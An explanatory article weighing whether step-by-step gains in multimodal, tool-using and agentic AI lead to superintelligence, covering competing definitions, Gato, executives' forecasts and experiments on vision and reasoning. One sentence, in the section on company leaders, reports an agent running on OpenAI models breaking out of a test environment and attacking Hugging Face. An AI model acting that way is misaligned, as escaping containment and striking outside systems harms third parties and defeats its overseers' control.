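# Do incremental advances in multimodal and tool-using AI lead to superintelligence?

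## The argument that small steps lead to superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since 2020, AI developers have added one ability after another to their systems, which now take in pictures and speech, search the web, write and run programs, operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and work for hours without help. Some researchers and company leaders believe these advances will lead to superintelligence. Critics reply that the advances will stall, that the usual tests measure the wrong thing, or that the prediction is hype. The dispute is hard to follow because the proponents' argument has several parts, and an objection to one may not refute the others.

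### Models, tools and agents

A large language model is a neural network, that is, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The pieces, known as tokens, are words or fragments of words. During training, developers run the network over an enormous body of existing text, compare its predictions with what actually follows, and adjust the parameters so that the true next token becomes a little more probable. For a text of L tokens, training pushes up the quantity

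log p(s₁, …, s_L) = log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s_L | s₁, …, s_{L−1}),

which is the log-probability that the network gives to the whole text, built up one prediction at a time. Further training then rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that pass some check.

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use. The model responds to a request by producing one token, which is added to the text, and then runs again on the longer text. Because the parameters don't change, the model's only record of the current task is its context window, the text it can take in at once. Developers can therefore improve a system either by training a better model or by building better tools and other software around the one they have.

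A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound, video or robot movements. In tool use, a model calls outside programs and uses what they return. For example, the model writes a search query in an agreed format, and ordinary software detects the request, runs the search and adds the results to the context. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results until a task is done. The scaffold is the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools, memory and instructions. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

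### From text to teams of agents

OpenAI's GPT-3, the 2020 model that convinced many researchers of the value of larger models, handled only text. Flamingo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, answered questions about pictures in April 2022, and in March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 could accept images as well as text. That same month, OpenAI began letting some users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, connect it to a web browser and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. ChatGPT added spoken conversation in September 2023. In February 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could process an hour of video.

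That October, the AI company Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a desktop, a capability called computer use. The scaffold sends a screenshot, the model returns a mouse movement or a keystroke, and the scaffold sends the next screenshot. In June 2025, Anthropic described a team of agents in which a lead agent splits a research question among several others and combines their findings.

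OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was one of the largest steps of these years, and it came from training that rewarded long written reasoning before the answer, not from a new sense such as vision or a new tool. Any estimate of how much vision or web search contributed to later progress has to subtract the gains from this kind of training first.

In 2026 the companies built these abilities into their main models. OpenAI added computer use to GPT-5.4, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities*, and made it a selling point of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that Astra could fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics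 problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

Google announced its newest frontier model on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The wider catalog in Google DeepMind's *Gemini* includes music, video, explorable virtual worlds and robots, although several of these come from separate, specialized models. In November OpenAI released two upgrades, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at professional documents, coding and computer use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists feats that include designing three working electronic devices from scratch, solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, and producing a formal, computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The OpenAI and Anthropic announcements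 describe hardly any new senses or tools, but rather systems that are getting better at things they could already do.

### Gato

The best-known statement of the idea that such a sequence needs only to continue came in May 2022, when DeepMind presented a system called Gato. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe a single network that used the same set of about 1.2 billion parameters to play Atari video games, caption photographs, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They hypothesized that more data, computing power and parameters, along with an ever broader range of training tasks, would extend such an agent "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest".

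Gato handled everything as a single stream of tokens. It numbered text fragments from 0 to 31,999, sorted continuous robot joint readings and torques into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 upward, represented button presses as whole numbers, and divided images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network learned to predict the next token, as an ordinary language model does, but its training score counted only text and actions, not observations. It therefore learned what to do in a scene without having to predict the scene. Gato played games through the simplest form of the agent loop, taking in an observation, producing an action token by token, passing the action to the console and receiving the next observation.

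Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, but a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44, so training on a wider range of tasks involved a trade-off at that scale. Gato learned by imitation, and the specialist agents that generated its game data still outscored it on Atari.

The most telling experiment for the path argument tested transfer. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data, trained smaller versions of Gato (364 million parameters) on different mixtures of the rest, and then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of the new tasks. On the two tasks that required no image processing, training on all the remaining data worked best, but training on only pictures and text didn't help with one and hurt performance on the other. Pictures and text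 did help on a task set in a natural-looking 3D maze. On Atari boxing, no prior training helped, and a network that started from random parameters seemed to do better than any of the others. Results were better with a robot arm. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time, against 0.5 percent for a system trained on those demonstrations alone. But Gato had already practiced stacking red on blue, so this is evidence of transfer from one stacking task to another and provides little evidence about whether training on text helps a robot.

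Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior contributors, drew a much bigger conclusion. Al-Sibai recounts in *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* that de Freitas was answering a pessimistic column about the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do anything a human can. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote. By scale he meant not only size but also better memory, faster operation and more modalities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the field, labeled the view "scaling-über-alles". He conceded that bigger models kept doing more impressive things, but objected that years of rising scores on some measures do not settle the matter. The essayist Gwern drew the opposite conclusion from the models released between GPT-3 and Gato, writing that "scaling continues; the curves have not bent".

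Gato's results could not show which of them was right. Reed and colleagues compared three model sizes and found that larger models did better with the same amount of data, but the largest was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and they measured performance on tasks the models had trained on. Progress since then fits de Freitas's view better than the view that gains would end in 2022. But it has not shown that scale was all that remained, because much of the improvement came from new ways of training models to reason.

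### The company leaders' version

By 2025 the heads of two large AI developers were writing about superintelligence as something near. In June of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". (The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and technological change becomes impossible to predict.) He gave a timetable of agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that "figure out novel insights" in 2026, and perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve", and he thought people would hardly notice a break because each wonder soon becomes routine.

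An exponential curve does look the same from every point along it, once rescaled to its height at that point, so no date stands out as the moment of takeoff. But Altman doesn't say what the curve measures. Revenue, benchmark scores or computing power can grow smoothly even if intelligence does not.

Altman is also confident because AI can speed up AI research, a reason that would hold even if the curve did not. He argues that doing "a decade's worth of research in a year" would change the rate of progress itself. He called the present state of affairs "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* retells his 1965 account of an "ultraintelligent machine"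 that improves itself. Altman also described physical loops, including robots that build more robots and profits that pay for more data centers.

Mark Zuckerberg based his case for superintelligence almost entirely on self-improvement. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 30, 2025, he reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", called the improvement slow but undeniable, and then wrote, "Developing superintelligence is now in sight." The letter gives no measurements. It presents glasses that see and hear what their wearer does as a way to deliver superintelligence to customers, not as a reason to expect it.

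Both men have since gone further. In July 2026 Altman said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the remark alongside an incident from the previous week, in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, says in the article that the agent was still pursuing a task humans had assigned and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down. In August Zuckerberg published a longer essay on personal superintelligence, which the Fortune reporter Osmonbekov (2026) summarizes as an agent that works around the clock for its owner, helping with sleep, exercise and baking. That description falls far short of an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually everything. In September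 Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to judge, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

All three sell the systems they describe, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't refute them. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed a more serious problem. If the transformation is gradual and daily life feels normal throughout, any new capability can be taken as another sign that it has begun. That interpretation must be made more specific before evidence can count for or against it.

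### Five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in steps. It seems to need the following.

1. New senses and tools add to general ability. A model that gains vision must get better at a wide range of work, and not only at describing pictures.
2. The gains lie on one scale, and that scale reaches superintelligence. If coding, captioning and form-filling are separate scales, a system might go far along each of them and still not be approaching superintelligence.
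3. The trend will continue far enough. This is a claim about extrapolation, the projection of a measured trend beyond the data behind it.
4. No missing ingredient stands in the way. A missing ingredient is an ability that superintelligence needs and that no amount of the present kind of progress would supply.
5. Developers will overcome the bottlenecks, perhaps with the help of AI's own research. A bottleneck is an input or a stage that cannot speed up with the rest and so limits the pace of the whole. Electricity supply is a candidate, and so is the time that a laboratory experiment takes.

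The advocates rely on different items on this list. De Freitas was in effect asserting that nothing is missing. Altman's smooth curve concerns the trend, and he assumes the single scale without saying so. Zuckerberg starts from AI's own research and says little about the rest. Refuting one advocate may therefore do little to weaken another's argument.

Since the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubt about each one adds up. Someone who gives the first premise an 80 percent chance, and each later one 80 percent assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set about 33 percent (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). This is only the chance that this particular argument succeeds, and superintelligence might arrive by some other route if it fails. One can also make the figure as low as one likes by splitting the argument into more premises and assigning 20 percent doubt to each.

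### Direction, speed and sufficiency

Even if the premises hold to some degree, they may support a weaker conclusion than their advocates want. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each prediction, he points out, combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, and it is possible to accept the first while doubting the second.

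Williams broadly counts himself a doubter, but he takes the evidence for the perspective seriously. Measured by how long skilled humans need, the software tasks that leading systems can complete half the time have doubled in length about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which bore out Altman's forecast of novel insights that year. Williams's first reason for doubt, which he calls default scepticism, is that the perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that at most they show the change will be slower, more uneven and less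 powerful than its proponents expect.

That last judgment holds for the sceptics he has in mind, who accept rapid progress but dispute its consequences. It does not hold for a critic who denies the second premise and thinks that today's gains lie on scales that never reach superintelligence, because that critic disputes the direction of progress itself. Default scepticism counts heavily against a prediction of superintelligence within a few years, but much less against the claim that AI is moving toward superhuman ability, since that claim sets no deadline.

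People who agree about the direction and speed of AI progress can still disagree about whether more of the same kind of progress would be enough without some new idea. Writing in Scientific American when the best coding agents could manage tasks of only a few hours, Deni Ellis Béchard suggested that AI still lacked flexible reasoning, which lets a person apply what they learn in one field to another. He also observed that humans still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. If he was right about flexible reasoning, current progress might be heading toward superintelligence but be unable to reach it without a new idea. Superintelligence might still arrive soon if someone found that idea quickly.

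If present methods lack an essential ingredient, AI agents built with those methods might discover it. The fourth premise would then be false, because more of the same would not have been enough, but small steps would still have led to superintelligence. So a critic who shows that something is missing has shown that present methods are not sufficient by themselves. To show that they will not lead to superintelligence, the critic would also have to argue that AI systems will not help find what is missing.

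## What would count as superintelligence

Whether incremental advances can lead to superintelligence depends on how capable an AI must be to qualify, and researchers set very different thresholds. Some definitions require an AI to outperform the best individual human at nearly everything, and one requires it to outperform an organization of tens of thousands of experts. Other writers use the word for an AI that equals experts.

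### Bostrom's definition

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social ability, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. It could be a computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters.

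The later version no longer specifies the best humans as the comparison. An AI that far outperformed the average person at chemistry, but not a good chemist, would fail the earlier version and might pass the later one. Both versions concern thinking rather than physical skill, so an AI that could design a robot but not lay bricks might still qualify.

The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

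*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to that chapter, illustrates the first two with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. A collective does best on work that divides into parts, and it loses time to communication among its members. Quality is harder to put a number on. Bostrom explains it by the gap between humans and other animals, and it would let a system carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. He thinks that any of the forms could eventually lead to the others. (A very fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one.)

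### DeepMind's levels

Bostrom's definition sets a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) instead proposed a grid of "Levels of AGI" that rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | Emerging AGI (ChatGPT in 2023) |
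| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Virtuoso AGI |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and it can exceed that level on some tasks without getting a higher rating. Learning new skills is one of those tasks. Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general, but they do not require it.

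They also did not say which tasks belong on the list or what share a system must pass, though they expected a very high share, probably short of 100 percent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the grid for allowing only "narrow" and "general" systems, and proposed five degrees of generality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), DeepMind's follow-up, says that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The grid therefore has a clear place for superintelligence, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a system has reached it.

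A later DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar. It uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and reserves ASI, artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts. As a rough minimum, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. It would do so on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity", which seems to include physical work such as plumbing, although the report leaves forecasts about robots aside.

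The standard for AGI also varies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI does not imply that it has reached superintelligence, because a system could meet either standard without outperforming any expert.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones, beginning with AI research. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate that research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company with a SAR would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This milestone concerns only one occupation, so a SAR might still be poor at interpreting medical scans or negotiating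 a contract.

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the requirement to other fields. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the accompanying test, the system arrives in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must be able to fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. Counting only remote jobs leaves out nearly all physical work. Because there might not be enough computers to automate all of these jobs at once, the system only has to be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

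The test looks easier to meet than the definition, because most remote jobs do not require one of the world's best experts. An AI as good as the ordinary employee might pass without matching those experts. The earlier definition required an AI only to equal top experts, but in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described TED-AI as both able to automate all white-collar work and better than top experts.

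The project places artificial superintelligence (ASI) above TED-AI. At nearly every cognitive task, an ASI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. This professional is the hypothetical median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, were trained to do the job. Otherwise the bar would depend on how many people enter each profession and how good they are.

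### Hard cases

None of the definitions counts a chess engine as a superintelligence. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human but does nothing else, so Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman narrow AI. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such systems "savants", a category that also includes the pocket calculator. Genewein and colleagues exclude DeepMind's AlphaGo because it only plays Go.

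A system might be able to prove a famous theorem but not to get an expense claim approved. This year's proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the first part easy to believe, and there is some evidence for the second. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities in several AI systems and found broadly the same uneven pattern in each. Language, general knowledge and social understanding were among the strongest abilities, and planning actions was among the weakest. The best performers were two Gemini 3 models. Google has since followed them with Gemini 4, so the estimated ability levels are out of date, and the pattern may be too.

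Whether this system counts as superintelligent depends on how a definition combines strengths and weaknesses. The Levels of AGI rate a system by the level it reaches on most tasks, so the proof would not raise its rating. In an average, a very high score in mathematics can make up for a low one in errands. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from such an average, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's mean performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. They do not apply it literally, and their requirement covers virtually all tasks, so the system would fail it if its trouble with errands were widespread. The system would not qualify as TED-AI either, since most office jobs involve errands of some kind. It might still be a SAR if AI research needs much more ability in mathematics than in errands.

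Failing a single task would not show that a system falls short of superintelligence, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* includes a diagram of a superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains.

A thousand ordinary agents working together are harder to classify. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one human brain. His example was that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A group of AI agents could hold such a conversation by giving one member access to the others' notes and letting it do the talking, and Bostrom's later definition of collective superintelligence allows a system of smaller minds to qualify. But the system would have to outstrip every current cognitive system, and a thousand ordinary agents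 would probably do that only on work that divides well, such as checking a million contracts.

Genewein and colleagues' standard is much further off. Ten thousand experts working for ten years supply 100,000 years of labor. A thousand agents would each have to do the work of 100 experts to match that in one year, even if they lost no time to coordination. Using more agents could reduce the work required of each, since their report accepts that one ASI might consist of millions of instances.

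Comparing an AI with humans raises the question of which tools the humans may use. An office worker with a search engine and a spreadsheet outperforms anyone with only a pencil at many cognitive tasks, but nobody would call the worker and tools together superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues observe that better technology keeps raising the human performance an AI would have to exceed. In the extreme case, people could equal an ASI at any task by building one and using it. Limiting humans to 2010 technology prevents this. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once a large group of humans can add virtually nothing to its performance.

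The definition of SAR bars the human researchers from using AI but presumably lets them use ordinary computers. Morris and colleagues left open which tools the humans should have and suggested that it might depend on the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. The choice matters especially for tool-using AI, because if a model may run code and search the web while the humans it is compared with may not, part of its lead comes from the tools.

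### Matching experts and far exceeding them

An AI could reach expert level at everything by fixing its weaknesses one at a time. Suppose it already equals the best lawyers and programmers but reads engineering drawings badly. Engineers can supply worked examples and grade its attempts, and once it has caught up, its developers can turn to the next weakness. New senses and tools might well bring this kind of progress. There are many cognitive tasks, and experts never write down some of their skills, but for every task there is a human who can show how it is done.

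Beyond the best expert there is nobody to copy. The AI Futures Project's arithmetic for another milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, shows how far beyond its definitions reach. It measures ability in standard deviations (a unit of spread) from the median researcher, and requires that

s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × [s(top human) − s(median human)].

Since the median researcher is at zero, the AI must be three times as far above the median as the top human. If the top human is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 160 exceeds on a normal curve, the AI must reach 7.5, which about one person in 30 trillion would exceed. The project makes sense of such numbers by imagining an endless supply of researchers from parallel Earths, but developers can't collect examples from those researchers.

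They would need some other source of improvement. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at chess by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. Proof-checking software can provide similar feedback in mathematics. It is less clear what could provide it for diplomacy or running a company, where results come slowly and nobody can replay events to see whether another decision would have been better.

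Even so, an AI that only matched experts would have large advantages over them. No human is a top expert in law, chemistry and medicine at once. Software can also run faster than a brain, and Genewein and colleagues note that developers can copy it exactly and let the copies share what they learn. A TED-AI running at ten times human speed would come close to Bostrom's speed superintelligence, even if none of its thoughts were beyond a human expert, but it would not meet the AI Futures Project's standard for ASI, which requires qualitatively better work. Whether this system counted as superintelligent would therefore depend on the definition used.

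This ambiguity affects current forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the estimate by Lifland and colleagues of a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, which he summarizes as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". Lifland and colleagues' own scale puts TED-AI one step below superintelligence. Tadepalli's usage is defensible, since Genewein and colleagues allow that broad expert-level performance is arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. But *the three ai pills*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI that merely did every job, including new ones, should not be called superintelligent. A forecaster who expects TED-AI in 2027 and one who doubts that anything will be far beyond human experts by then may not disagree.

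The wording of a question can change a forecast even when the events described are nearly the same. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that did every task better than humans could presumably do every job, so the difference between the two events seems unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

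### Questions to ask of a claim

These questions help to pin down any claim that superintelligence is near, far off or already here.

1. Whom must the AI beat: the median person, the best expert or a large organization?
2. Must it match them or far exceed them, and do speed and the number of copies count toward the margin?
3. Which tasks count, how many may it fail, and do they include physical work?
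4. What tools may each side use, and from what year?
5. Who chooses the test, and when? *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that even the Levels of AGI have no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so someone could still pick the test after seeing the result.

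## What new senses add to a model's ability

The first premise of the argument is that new senses and tools make a model more capable in general. Vision is the most studied sense, and it could help in three ways. It might let a model do new tasks, such as reading an X-ray, improve its reasoning even on tasks that involve no images, or give it an understanding of the physical world that text cannot. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the others, although enthusiasts often treat it that way.

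### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user sends a photograph of two mugs and types, "Which mug is on the left?" A typical research model first shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, each of which is three numbers, for red, green and blue. It then cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches, with 588 numbers in each. A matrix W, whose entries the model learned during training, converts each patch p into a vector

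x = Wp,

which is a list of numbers as long as the list that represents a text token (2,048 numbers in some of Meta's experiments).

From then on the network handles patches and words in much the same way. It takes in the 256 patch vectors, followed by the vectors for the question. Its attention layers let each position draw on others, so the patches showing a red handle and the word "left" can both affect the result. The network then returns a probability for every possible next token, as it does for plain text, and "red" should get the highest.

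*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) calls this design early fusion, because one network combines the data types from the start. The common alternative is late fusion, in which a separate network, the encoder, first processes the image and passes its results to a language model. Google's PaLM-E (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a model for directing robots, used late fusion. It connected a vision encoder of 22 billion parameters to a language model of 540 billion, and it could take image vectors anywhere in a sentence.

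Late fusion lets developers reuse a language model they already have, while a native multimodal model trains on all its data types from scratch. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, with up to 4 billion active parameters, and found that early and late fusion did about equally well with the same computing power when both started from scratch. Early fusion did slightly better in the smaller models.

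Other senses need only a different way of making the vectors. A model can treat video as a series of pictures, but the number of tokens grows quickly. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens. For sound, an encoder converts short slices of the recording into vectors. Movement can be an output as well as an input. Gato produced numbered tokens for a robot's joints, whereas PaLM-E wrote steps in English, such as "pick up the sponge", and a separate controller moved the arm.

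### New tasks

Vision lets a model do new tasks, such as reading an X-ray, but it is less obvious how much it adds to tasks already used to measure intelligence. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives exam scores with and without images. With images, GPT-4's score rose from 161 to 163 on the law school admission test, from 700 to 710 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, and from 157 to 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the graduate admission test. Its score on a chemistry olympiad fell from 38 to 36 out of 60. The bar exam has no images, so vision could not change that score. The report concludes that vision had relatively little effect on most of the exams.

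Pictures mattered more in Brazil's university admission exam, where 43 percent of the mathematics questions require them. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 54.55 percent on the 2023 mathematics paper without images, 65.91 percent with them, and 75 percent when written captions replaced them. Without the images, the model apparently lacked information rather than the ability to reason about it, and it used that information better in words than in pictures.

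More recent models were still weak at basic visual tasks at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 388 questions about visual skills that children acquire early, such as following a line through a tangle or matching an object to its shadow. The images require little reading or cultural knowledge, and two experts had to agree on each answer. Adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, and in a smaller pilot study it did worse than six-year-olds. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, and the best model scored only 20.5 percent at counting blocks in a 3D pile, which the human testers did perfectly.

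The results were also oddly uneven. Gemini got 83.3 percent on one kind of line-tracing question, where most of the others scored zero, and 13.2 percent on another kind. Google and OpenAI have both replaced the models in this comparison, so the January scores don't show the current limit.

Chen and colleagues suspect that models struggle partly because they have to answer in words. A person solving a maze draws the path, and a model that generates video can do something similar. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes giving Google's Veo 3 a still picture and an instruction, from which it generates an eight-second clip of, for example, something moving through a maze. Google had not trained a separate model to solve mazes. Researchers hope that video generators will become general-purpose vision systems, much as language models came to handle most tasks involving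 text.

*Reasoning via Video* (2025) tested several such generators on five kinds of maze-like puzzle. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored between 95 and 97 percent on maze fidelity, which measures whether the maze stays unchanged. This is easier than solving the maze, since a marker can pass through a wall without altering it. On a separate score for obeying the rules, Sora 2 got between 3.2 and 4.1, and the better version of Veo 3.1 got between 1.5 and 2.8. Chen and colleagues likewise found that image and video generators showed promise at tracing and spotting differences but were not yet reliable.

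### Better reasoning

If vision improved reasoning in general, a model trained on pictures should do better on text-only tests. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked this by training models on 250 billion tokens of text and giving some of them up to 75 billion multimodal tokens as well. Their largest model, with 3 billion active parameters, averaged 44.8 on 16 text benchmarks without the multimodal data and 46.0 with all of it. The gain is small, and the second version trained on 30 percent more tokens in total.

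Spatial reasoning seemed to gain more. On written questions about mazes and maps, the largest model scored 36.0 without multimodal training and 41.4 with it. But the text-only model had scored 40.3 at the previous checkpoint (a saved copy from earlier in training), so the apparent gain is not much larger than the noise. The comparison across six model sizes provides better evidence. The advantage was marginal in the smallest model and grew in the larger ones.

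Multimodal training also has a price. Wu and colleagues estimated how much more computing power a model needs to predict text as well as one trained only on text. Let r be the ratio of multimodal to text tokens, and Γ the fraction of the enlarged budget that the model needs. The total requirement, relative to text-only training, is

(1 + r) × Γ.

They estimated Γ at 0.952 when r = 0.1, which means 4.7 percent more computing power, and at 0.899 when r = 0.3, which means 16.9 percent more. This is a small increase for a new sense, but a developer who cared only about text would do better to leave the pictures out, unless the text included many maze problems.

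Experiments at Meta suggest that language data helps vision more than visual data helps language. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) held visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, which improved performance on every category of visual question. Adding picture-understanding data to a fixed amount of text made language scores slightly worse. The pictures themselves may not be the cause, since *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that video without captions did not harm text prediction on ordinary web pages. Captioned images harmed it slightly, perhaps because captions are unlike ordinary prose.

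Average scores can conceal a change in how a model reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for one by interfering with models as they worked. At each layer, a network represents a token as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged such lists for text and for images and took the difference, which defines a direction v (scaled to length one). Then they removed that direction while the model answered questions containing no images:

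h ← h − (h · v)v.

Removing one direction from Chameleon, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, lowered its accuracy at following written instructions for moving around a grid by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy at true-or-false logic by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, and removing the same direction from a matched text-only model made little difference. So Chameleon was using something it had learned from visual training to solve problems posed in words.

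But a model may come to depend on what it learned from images and still perform no better than one trained only on text. The pattern also varied between models. In the Qwen family, text-only versions already depended on a similar direction, and visual training strengthened the dependence. Text evidently contains a good deal of spatial information. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a different kind of experiment, in which changing the text a model was trained on affected how well it later learned to see.

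Adding vision to a trained language model can weaken its existing abilities. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), a small Qwen model lost 23.5 points on grade-school mathematics after training on image questions, and 18.6 points if it had first been trained on raw video. Developers can reduce the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training or by using a larger model. The smallest PaLM-E lost 87.3 percent of its language-generation performance relative to the original language model, while the largest lost 3.9 percent.

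At least one result supports a general benefit. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on visual problems raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge and reasoning, by 4.07 points. But the training data contained long written chains of reasoning about the pictures, and this text could account for the gain.

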